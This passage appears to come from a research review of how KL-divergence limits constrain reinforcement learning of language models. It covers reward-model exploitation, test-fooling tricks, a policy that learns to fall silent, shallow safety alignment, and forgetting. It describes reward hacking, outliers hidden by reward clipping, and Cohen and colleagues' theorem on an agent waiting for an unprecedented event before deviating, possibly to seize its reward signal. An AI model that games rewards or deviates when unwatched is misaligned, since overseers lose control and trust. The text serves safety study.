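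They also tried adding heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards, but the settings they list for those runs include only Rényi penalties. The runs therefore don't show how a KL penalty would have performed. The noise also averages to zero for every response, so it makes training less stable without raising any response's average reward.

In another experiment, the extreme rewards came from flaws in the reward model. Reward models give very high scores to some nonsensical token sequences, and a policy can learn to produce them. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored the responses without seeing the prompts. A separate reward model from OpenAssistant provided the gold scores. With a KL penalty, the Skywork score kept rising as divergence grew, while the gold score rose at first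 and then fell. Very high Skywork scores were more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

This is better evidence of a real vulnerability than the transformed scores are, but it doesn't establish that the reward was heavy-tailed under the base model. Zhang and colleagues compared the tails after training with different penalties, so their measurements describe trained policies rather than the base model. Exceeding the normal benchmark they used also doesn't show that a tail is heavy, because an exponential tail, which is light, would exceed it too.

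### Did quality fall at a small KL divergence?

None of these experiments found the pattern in Corollary 1, where proxy reward grows very large while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. In the runs of Zhang and colleagues, the gold score improved with moderate divergence and collapsed with further divergence. This suggests that a policy can exploit the proxy while staying relatively close to the base model in KL, but a fall that begins only after a rise is ordinary overoptimization. The curves of Gao and colleagues also begin with an improvement.

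The experiments are therefore evidence that small movements away from the base model usually improve average quality. They are weak evidence about rare behavior, because 128 test prompts would almost never reveal a harmful response that occurs once in 100,000. Gao and colleagues warn that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could substantially change behavior while the KL divergence stays small. They give this as a reason not to use KL to compare different optimization methods, but they did not test the claim.

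### Ceilings on the reward

Real rewards always have a maximum, as Kwa and colleagues accept, but how much this limits the problem the theorems describe depends on how high the maximum is. With the t^−3 tail, raising the average by 15 took 0.15 nats when the policy could use scores above 1,000. If no score exceeded 100, a policy could get the same gain by moving probability onto scores between 50 and 100, but this would take about 2.3 nats. A maximum of 100 therefore offers real protection, while a maximum of a billion would offer almost none. A developer can't tell which case applies just from knowing that a maximum exists.

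Developers can impose a low ceiling by clipping the rewards. Kwa and colleagues agree that this prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they are concerned that it can misstate the goal when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. In their example, clipping removes a stock-trading agent's incentive to consider huge gains or losses. If a developer clips each result at $1 million in either direction, a trade with a 99% chance of gaining $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $500 million has an expected reward equivalent to a gain of $980,000. The trade's true expected value is a loss of about $4 million.

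Clipping does less harm when the reward is already only a rough proxy. Kwa and colleagues cite work on Atari games, where researchers commonly clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

A pass/fail reward, such as whether a program passes its tests, is bounded and so has no heavy tail, but training on it can still turn a rare form of cheating into the model's usual answer. Under the optimal policy, two passing responses to the same prompt keep the relative odds they had under the base model. Training therefore doesn't favor a trick that fools the tests over an honest solution, but on a hard problem the base model may already be much more likely to produce the trick. Suppose it solves a problem honestly once in a million tries and fools the tests once in a thousand. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy passes about 96% of the time, and about 99.9% of those passes are tricks. The KL divergence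 on that prompt is about 6.4 nats.

### Would anyone notice?

An early online account of the theorems said that someone who saw only the trained policy's outputs might find it impossible to tell whether the policy was exploiting reward errors, because it would match the base model almost all the time. A reader objected that training has to sample the extreme responses to learn them, and that if such rare responses earn rewards large enough to change the policy, the developer should easily spot them as outliers. The researchers who proved the theorems called this a fair criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

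The objection is convincing for ordinary training runs. In the example where typical responses score 1 or 2 and 1% score above 1,000, a batch of 500 would contain about five of the high-scoring responses. A developer who logs the highest reward in each batch would notice them immediately, even if the average reward and KL divergence looked normal.

The reader allowed one exception but called it speculative. A model might work out how its reward function behaves and then produce extreme responses it had never tried in training. The authors still had a similar concern, that future training methods might make models pursue reward more consistently in unfamiliar situations, or might rely on internal processes that people can't inspect for outliers. They had no particular sense that the field was heading that way.

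Looking for outliers also works less well once a developer has clipped the rewards. With a pass/fail reward, a response that passes the tests without solving the task scores 1, just as a correct solution does, so the reward log doesn't distinguish them. Clipping removes the incentive to seek extreme errors, but it also removes the easiest way to notice that the reward model is wrong. A developer can avoid this by also logging the unclipped scores, if there are any.

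### Updating the reward model

The theorems assume a fixed reward function, but a developer can collect new human judgments on the trained policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate how much this would help. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each. Every stage then gains (d/k) · (a − b·ln(d/k)), and the total is

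d · (a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

Retraining therefore adds b·d·ln k to the gold score. By this formula, two stages instead of one would double the highest achievable gain and move the peak to four times the KL divergence. The gain would grow without limit as stages were added, which cannot be right. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the stages become very short. The formula also assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage, and that the distances add up.

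More data of the same kind helps much less. Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each. The peak gain grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, although ln M fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(ln M) increases by only about 40%. All the comparisons used responses from the base model, so they contain little information about the unusual responses that a heavily optimized policy writes. Retraining on the new policy's outputs adds data about those responses, so there is good reason to expect it to help more.

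In the online discussion, the authors agreed that updating the reward model could matter a lot. One of them argued that most metrics work in practice only because people notice when a metric stops tracking what they care about and then fix it. If the reward model is as capable as the policy and keeps receiving new data, its errors might stay smaller than real differences in quality. They concluded that developers should not train AI systems to maximize a fixed, heavy-tailed reward.

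Updating the reward model still depends on someone finding its errors. If a bad response appears once in 100,000 conversations and raters compare 10,000 new pairs of responses, they have about an 18% chance of seeing it at all.

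## Spending the whole KL budget in one unfamiliar situation

A KL budget limits the total divergence over a response or an episode, but not how much of it occurs at any one point. A policy can use nearly all of the budget on a single switch to an unusual pattern. If the base model tends to continue patterns already in the text, continuing the new pattern adds almost no divergence.

### Paying once to change a pattern

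Suppose a language model writes the teacher's lines in a conversation. The base model leaves every reply empty in one conversation out of 10,000, and leaves a random 1% of replies empty in the others. The table shows the KL divergence from the base model for a trained policy that leaves every reply empty.

| Reply | Base model's probability of an empty reply, if all earlier ones were empty | KL cost (nats) |
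|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 4.60 |
| 2nd | 2.0% | 3.92 |
| 3rd | 50% | 0.68 |
| 4th | 99% | 0.01 |
| All later replies together | over 99.9% each | 0.0001 |

Each empty reply is evidence that this is one of the silent conversations, and by the fourth the base model predicts silence almost as confidently as the trained policy does. The total KL divergence is ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, whether the conversation has ten replies or ten thousand. As the conversation gets longer, the average per reply falls toward zero, even though the teacher's behavior has changed completely.

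The same limit holds for any pattern that has weight w in the base model's predictions. The base model gives every text at least w times the probability that the pattern gives it, so the log-likelihood ratio can't exceed ln(1/w). The 10 nats per response in the developer's first run would be enough to allow the switch to silence.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that made this kind of switch. Their base model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and the policy, a single trained layer on top of Mixtral, wrote the teacher's. A classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and this score was the policy's reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

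They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they made the penalty strong enough to prevent this, the policy never started learning. So they designed a network that kept the KL divergence for the whole episode within a cap of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

With 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. A cheerful reply could score up to twice as much, but empty exchanges use so few tokens that many more of them fit into an episode. The policy even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to change the spacing or make silence certain, but the policy still used almost all of it to make silence more likely,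 with moderate success. In both cases, a large share of the KL divergence came in the first few replies.

Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it preferred the first policy named in each row, with margins of error of about 2 to 5 points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat policy against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
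| 20-nat policy against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 17.7% | 14.3% |

They also continued the training with episodes of 512 tokens and the same caps, which halved the KL allowed per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, though a developer watching the per-token figure might have expected the policy to become more like the base model. The extra three million training steps may explain some of that rise, but the longer episodes clearly didn't reduce the change in behavior. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence rather than KL per token.

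### Where ordinary training makes its changes

Safety training can work by a similar switch. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their pretrained base models. They measured the KL divergence between each safety-trained model and its base at every token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

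A second test shows why a few tokens can be enough. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The pretrained models could already continue a refusal, so safety training mainly had to make them start one. (A training log would contain different KL figures, because these came from harmful text rather than the trained models' own answers.)

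*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the concentration to the training signal. Once a refusal has begun, the base model tends to stay consistent with it, so the later tokens are already likely and contribute only small gradients.

Other training methods can spread the change across more tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training order that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as DPO, a common preference-training method, and 2.7 times as strongly between token positions 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) studies a model that writes an assessment of the conversation before it decides whether to help. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most near the decision.

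Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also changes a model's predictions at relatively few token positions. *Sparse but Critical* compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions of it trained on mathematics. The predictions were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions after training with SimpleRL and at more than 83% after training with DAPO, even though DAPO has no KL penalty. On average, the changes were largest near the start of a response and increased again slightly toward the end. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, changed many more positions.

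The Qwen researchers tested how much these few positions matter by swapping tokens between the models on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The base model wrote each solution, but the researchers took the next token from the trained model wherever the two predictions differed substantially. With SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per solution, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Inserting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered its accuracy back to 8%. The DAPO model had an accuracy of about 45%, and matching it took about 280 changed tokens, or 8%.

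These gains grew gradually as the researchers swapped more tokens, so they don't come from a single switch like the teacher's silence. But they show that a model can solve three to five times as many problems while most of its next-token predictions barely change.

### Staying close to an imitator of people

Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with future agents much more capable than their silent teacher. Suppose designers trust a group of people never to do certain dangerous things. They train a base model to imitate those people, then limit an agent's KL divergence from the base model, hoping this also keeps the agent's behavior close to theirs.

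A small average KL divergence may not guarantee small behavioral change, because the base model only approximately imitates people. Training it to predict people's actions makes KL(people ‖ base model) small. Because people come first in this divergence, it increases only slightly when the base model gives a small probability to something people never do.

If there are only two possible actions, and the people never take one that the base model takes 0.5% of the time, KL(people ‖ base model) is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the base model exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the people never do. The two measurable divergences, KL(people ‖ base model) and KL(agent ‖ base model), can be made arbitrarily small without changing this.

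KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite only because the people's probability of taking the action is exactly zero. If they took it once in a billion times, the divergence would be about 0.07 nats, which is still 14 times the base model's imitation error.

Cohen and colleagues think something similar happened with the silent teacher. A policy that always falls silent can stay within 10 nats only if the base model falls silent in at least one conversation in 22,000. They doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you."

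This is a guess, since nobody counted such conversations. It also works less well for a policy that falls silent only some of the time. A policy that fell silent in half of its conversations could stay within 10 nats even if only one real teacher in two billion did the same. Mixtral also learned from text other than records of real lessons, and blank worksheets or broken transcripts may have taught it that a teacher's lines can be empty.

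A developer who trusts the base model because of months of testing, rather than because it imitates people, has less reason to worry about the two-outcome case. But in situations the tests didn't cover, the developer is again relying on the base model to have learned what people would do.

### Little constraint after an unprecedented event

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator in a situation where something happens for the first time. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrives. Trusted people took the early actions in the data, so the imitator's later predictions imitate them.

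An event can be any condition on the history so far, such as "the next action will probably send an email to the White House". According to the theorem, when an event occurs for the first time, some policy can get nearly the highest utility available while its total KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life stays below a fixed limit.

1. Take any program in the mixture, such as one that predicts the people very accurately. Another program makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts that the people will start maximizing the agent's utility function.
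2. The second program needs only some extra code, Δ bits long. The code has to recognize the event, compute the utility function, and search for a policy that reaches a chosen level of utility.
3. The second program's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the first one's.
4. The event has never happened before, so the two programs have made identical predictions. No amount of past data can have changed the ratio between their weights.
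5. This is true of every program in the mixture, so programs that predict the switch hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the total weight.
6. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The KL divergence is at most Δ · ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

The last step is the argument from the teacher example, with 2^−Δ in place of one in 10,000. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit in nats.) The limit doesn't depend on the people's actual habits, so it would be the same if they had never done anything like what the near-optimal policy does, and never would.

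The proof doesn't establish how large Δ is in practice. If the extra code took 100 bytes, the limit would be about 555 nats, far more than the caps in the teacher experiment. But an agent that writes a million tokens at 0.01 nats per token has a lifetime budget of 10,000 nats, well above that limit.

The agent can also wait for an unprecedented event before deviating from the base model. KL divergence adds up over time, so copying the base model until then uses none of the budget. This works only if the agent loses little utility by waiting.

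The danger of such a switch depends on two premises that the theorem doesn't prove. The first is that near-maximal utility is bad for people. Cohen and colleagues defend it with earlier arguments that a very capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and stopping anyone from interfering. The second is that the agent is clever enough to find such a strategy.

### Why more data helps so slowly

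In Theorem 1, the amount of training data matters only through how complicated the event must be, even though more data should also make the imitator more accurate. As the history gets longer, the simple events have already happened, so an event has to be more complicated to be new. Recognizing it takes more code, which raises the KL divergence that the agent needs.

Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in a person's last month of life with the simplest one in their second month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "step number T has arrived", because some very large numbers have very short descriptions.

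The simplest such number may be too far off for an agent to wait for, but nearer ones are also simple. After a million steps, the next power of two is 2²⁰, and after a trillion steps it is 2⁴⁰. Writing 40 in binary takes one more bit than writing 20, so for this kind of event, a million times as much data raises the limit on the required KL divergence by only about 0.7 nats.

A real language model probably doesn't assign any noticeable probability to people changing their behavior at step 2⁴⁰. Cohen and colleagues offer a more practical comparison with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

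### From an ideal predictor to a language model

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They think the results still matter because Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its problems may also appear in real systems as they improve. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. If real networks assign lower probability to strange behavior than the ideal predictor does, an agent would need more KL divergence to exploit them.

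The teacher experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a trained policy can push a base model into a simple pattern, and that continuing the pattern then adds little KL divergence. It doesn't show a policy waiting for an unprecedented event or doing the elaborate planning that the theorem allows. The proof also relies on a strategy being simple because it is optimal. Silence was a simple strategy, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that its simplicity didn't come from being optimal.

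The setup also made silence unusually rewarding. The only reward function gave half marks for an empty reply. The student was the same language model with almost no randomness, so it readily stayed silent too. A real student would probably have asked what was wrong. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one of their four 10-nat runs because it had earned much less reward than the others, so the results describe policies that had optimized the reward successfully.

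The online post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* is more optimistic. It argues that modern training methods limit how much a policy changes, so a model that has learned to carry people out of burning buildings shouldn't suddenly try to blow up a building to get them out faster. It would do so only if similar strategies had already worked for it. One reader replied that KL mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrict long-term plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead to the conclusion that it should cheat.

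The optimistic view is reasonable for plans whose every step remains unlikely under the base model. If the base model gives each of ten steps a probability of 1%, even given the earlier steps, carrying out the plan adds 46 nats of KL. The reader's objection is reasonable for plans that the base model would continue once someone had started them. KL gives much less protection against these, because only the switch to the plan adds much KL.

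### An imitator that asks for help

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make the problem worse. With a cap of 0.05 on total variation distance, a policy could move 5% of its probability onto the highest-scoring course of action, even if the base model would never take it. A finite KL budget prevents this, because the policy can't take any action to which the base model gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation cap, only actions that maximize expected utility gain probability. This would happen even if the base model imitated people perfectly.

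They instead propose replacing the base model with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which is designed to be pessimistic about what the person it imitates might do. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of that person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose.

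Suppose two models are plausible. One predicts that the person will reply with probability 90% and wait with probability 10%, while the other predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator replies 60% of the time, waits 10% and asks for help the other 30%. If a third plausible model assigns zero probability to replying, the imitator never replies without asking for help.

As long as the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator can't give an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so an agent that stays within a KL budget measured from the imitator also stays within that budget measured from the person. The ordinary base model did not provide this guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a move from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

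The guarantee requires the true model to be among those the imitator considers, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept is often unrealistic. Designers also have to choose a number α, which sets how implausible a model has to be before the imitator ignores it. If the true model has a prior weight of one in a million, α has to be one in 100 million to keep that model among those considered with probability at least 99%.

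A small α means more requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubed asking probabilities over all time is finite, so requests must become rarer. But with those values and only two possible actions, their upper bound on the sum is about 5 × 10³¹, which is too large to be reassuring in practice.

Results were much better in a toy example, where the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million possible models of the employee it was imitating. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or about 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

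Nobody has tested the method as a base model for a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate it at that scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. An agent constrained to stay close to the pessimistic imitator would also sometimes refuse to act, so people would have to remain available.

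In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another pointed out that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, and expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible performance.

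Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, take an approach that doesn't limit KL divergence. Their agent maximizes expected reward most of the time. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and potentially a lot to lose. When its expected reward falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over.

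The trouble in Theorem 1 arises because an ideal predictor can't rule out that people will suddenly change their behavior. This design makes use of the fact that the predictor also can't rule out that a new event will be followed by disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent never triggers a simple unprecedented event before a mentor has done so. They also prove that the agent learns to perform about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time.

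The required L doubles with each extra bit of complexity in the event, so guarding against events that take ten more bits to describe requires an L about 1,000 times larger. The limit on how often the agent may have to hand over control rises in the same proportion. The agent avoids harmless new events as well as harmful ones, and it is only as safe as its mentors. Like the ideal predictor in Theorem 1, it isn't computable. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor that lacks its restrictions and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

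## Prompts the average does not cover

A reported KL divergence can be small even when behavior changes a lot on some kinds of prompts, because each kind counts only in proportion to its share of the training prompts. This can happen without the strategy that worried Cohen and colleagues, in which an agent saves its whole KL budget for an unfamiliar situation.

### What one kind of prompt adds

Suppose one training prompt in 10,000 asks about drug doses for infants, and the trained policy's KL divergence from the base model is 20 nats on those prompts. That is enough for the policy to always give an answer that the base model gives once in 485 million tries. These prompts add only 20/10,000, or 0.002 nats, to the average. The developer's second run averaged 0.01 nats per response, so such prompts could account for a fifth of that average.

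The change is hard to spot in a training log. If the developer estimates the KL divergence from batches of 1,000 prompts, about 90% of the batches contain no dose question. The rest usually contain one, which raises the estimate by about 0.02 nats, a difference that looks like noise. A service that answers ten million prompts a day in the same mix gets about 1,000 dose questions daily. If dose questions had never come up in training, they would not affect the average.

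### Guarantees that still hold

The average limits how many prompts can have a large KL divergence. If a share s of the prompts each have at least k nats, those prompts add at least s·k to the average, and the other prompts can't offset this because KL divergence is never negative. So s is at most the average divided by k, which is Markov's inequality. With an average of 0.01 nats, at most 1% of prompts can have 1 nat or more, and at most one in 2,000 can have 20 nats or more.

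Combined with Pinsker's inequality, this limits the share of prompts on which behavior can change by a given amount. Changing the frequency of a behavior by 50 percentage points on a prompt requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats there, so a change that large can occur on at most 2% of prompts. For a change of 10 points, the limit is half of all prompts, which is a weak guarantee. In the developer's first run, the average was 10 nats per response, so every prompt could have a divergence of 10 nats.

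The developer also can't learn from Markov's inequality which prompts changed. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in models altered to stop them from producing hazardous material. The average KL divergence from the original model was low on ordinary instructions, but the output changed radically on a long tail of prompts, and on one narrow group of prompts the altered model wrote gibberish.

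A second guarantee covers a change in the mix of prompts. Suppose no prompt is more than B times as likely in deployment as in training. Then

average KL in deployment = Σ d(x)·KL(x) ≤ B · Σ t(x)·KL(x) = B · (average KL in training),

where d(x) and t(x) are the probabilities of prompt x in deployment and in training. The table starts from 0.01 nats in training and gives the largest change in any behavior's average frequency, in percentage points.

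| B | Highest average KL in deployment (nats) | Largest change in average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22.4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 70.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.998 |

The average KL can equal the bound. If a children's hospital uses the model only for dose questions, those prompts are 10,000 times as common there as in training, and their contribution to the average KL rises from 0.002 nats to 20 nats.

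If deployment includes a prompt that training never produces, B is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This is always the case if t(x) describes only the finite list of training prompts, since hardly any user will type one of them word for word. The bound is useful only if t(x) describes the process that produced those prompts. The developer should then measure the KL divergence on fresh prompts from the same process, because the model may have changed more or less on the prompts it trained on.

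If a share ε of deployment prompts falls outside the training distribution, and B applies to the rest, the limit on the change in any behavior's average frequency becomes √(B·KL/2) + ε. With an average KL of 0.01 nats, B = 4 and ε = 1%, that is about 15 percentage points. The model's behavior can change completely on that 1% of prompts.

The two prompt distributions need to be more than close on average. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) proves that, however small the KL divergence between two distributions, the worst scores drawn from them can be arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment.

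### Maximum and average KL in trust-region methods

Reinforcement learning researchers faced the same choice between a maximum and an average when they tried to guarantee that each training update would improve a policy. Schulman and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, estimated a new policy's performance from data that the old policy had collected. They proved that the true performance is no lower than this estimate minus

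C · (maximum over states of the KL divergence between the old and new policies).

A state is what the policy bases its next action on, which for a language model is the prompt plus the text so far. The constant C is 4εγ/(1 − γ)². Here ε is the most that any single action can gain or lose relative to the old policy's usual choice, and γ is the discount on future rewards. At γ = 0.99, C is about 40,000ε, so the guarantee allows only very small updates.

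Nobody can check every possible state, so in practice Schulman and colleagues limited the average KL divergence over sampled states. In a small control problem where they could also limit the maximum, the two versions had similar results, but their proof covered only the version that limited the maximum.

Achiam and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that uses the average KL divergence over the states the old policy visits. The possible shortfall in performance grows with the square root of that average. The bound also depends on the largest expected gain or loss in any single state, so one rare state in which the new policy does very badly loosens it. The performance it covers is itself an average over the same starting states as before. For a language model, a bound of this kind supports using the average KL to judge average quality on the training prompts,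 but gives no assurance about particular prompts, such as questions about infant doses.

Trust-region methods also measure each update from the latest version of the policy. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* distinguishes this from measuring drift from a fixed reference model, and the two measurements can differ greatly. Suppose a policy chooses a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each update moves the mean by 0.14 in the same direction. Each update has a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats from the previous policy, but after 100 updates the divergence from the original policy is about 100 nats.

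### Forgetting on the old task's own prompts

Catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages old abilities, is a good test of how well the KL divergence on one set of prompts predicts behavior on another.

On the old task's own prompts, the KL divergence can exactly equal the increase in loss. A model's log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. Training on something else therefore raises the loss by the average of log(old probability / new probability). If the old model's predictions matched the true distribution of answers, this average is the KL divergence with the old model first. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) derives forgetting on a fully learned task this way.

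*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) applies Pinsker's inequality to average rewards on the old task and measures the KL divergence on the old policy's responses to that task's prompts. This doesn't require the old model to be perfect. The paper also notes that a penalty on the new task's data can prevent forgetting only if those data are close enough to the old task's.

A general-purpose model has too many old tasks to measure each one, so it would be convenient if the KL divergence on the new task predicted what happened to the old ones.

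### The case that KL predicts change elsewhere

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, report that it does. Their clearest result comes from a small three-layer image classifier. They trained it on two tasks, recognizing clothes and telling even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for any even number, so many labelings were correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone, using reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothes.

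Forgetting followed one curve for all the training methods when plotted against the KL divergence on the digit images. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96 (it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting) when the KL was computed with the base model first, and 0.93 with the trained model first, as in preference training. Using total variation distance instead gave an R² of 0.80. The size of the changes to the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

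Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether KL itself matters or just happens to be smaller under reinforcement learning. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the original network's predictions, then trained a network on labels drawn from it with supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot even less than the networks trained with reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that, in this setting, the distribution a network learns matters more than the algorithm used to train it.

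The fit was weaker for language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, without a KL penalty, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, R² was 0.71. They attribute the remaining variation to noisy measurements and point out that the fit's errors average zero. But the errors of any least-squares fit with an intercept average zero, so this doesn't show that noise is the cause.

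The researchers acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger KL divergence on the new task disrupts old abilities. One clue is that, in the image classifier, training steps with larger KL changes on digits tended to move the shared weights in directions that made the network worse at classifying clothes.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares six fine-tuned versions of one base model as the strength of the fine-tuning varies. Their failure rates follow six different curves when plotted against that strength, but the curves roughly coincide over a 10,000-fold range of failure rates when plotted against KL divergence. But the paper uses KL only to decide where to take measurements, and cautions that KL "does not certify the extrapolation" to rarer failures.

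### Similar KL, different losses

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker version of the same relationship in Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then measured how much accuracy it lost on other tasks, including two safety tests. Across 18 trained models, this loss had a correlation of 0.52 with KL divergence on the new task.

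Even that correlation comes largely from the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually had a small KL divergence and always had little forgetting. Among the 12 supervised models alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about 0.37.

| Model | Training | KL on the new task | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
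| Llama 1B | Instructions, copying its own correct answers | 52.4 | 6.9 |
| Llama 1B | Instructions, copying a larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 1B | Arithmetic, reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | General knowledge, copying its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Arithmetic, reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 |

The first two rows have the same base model and task. Their KL divergences differ by about 17%, but one model lost nearly four times as much accuracy as the other. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable, because the tasks call for different kinds of answers, and Chen and colleagues estimated each KL divergence from only 100 examples. Still, the Qwen model with a KL divergence of 3.0 lost more accuracy than the one with 34.9.

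They also found that removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They instead credit the low forgetting to the training data, which in reinforcement learning consists of the model's own current outputs. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model trained on answers it had written at the start of each round.

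*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) finds an even less stable relationship in models that learn new facts from documents. KL divergence on the training data correlated moderately with forgetting for one set of documents and often negatively for another, though each correlation rests on six data points. Adding a KL penalty also had uneven results. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 37% on a hard mathematics test before training. After fine-tuning on invented news stories, it scored 24% without the penalty and 36% with it. After fine-tuning on biomedical documents, it scored 30% without the penalty and 28% with it.

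*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* agree that reinforcement learning changes models less and causes less forgetting. They disagree about how well KL ranks models trained with the same method, which matters to a developer choosing between two finished runs. On present evidence, a large KL divergence on training prompts is a useful warning sign, but a small one doesn't show that the model's behavior is intact. Both papers measure forgetting by average benchmark scores, so neither can show whether behavior changed on a rare kind of prompt.

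### Emergent misalignment

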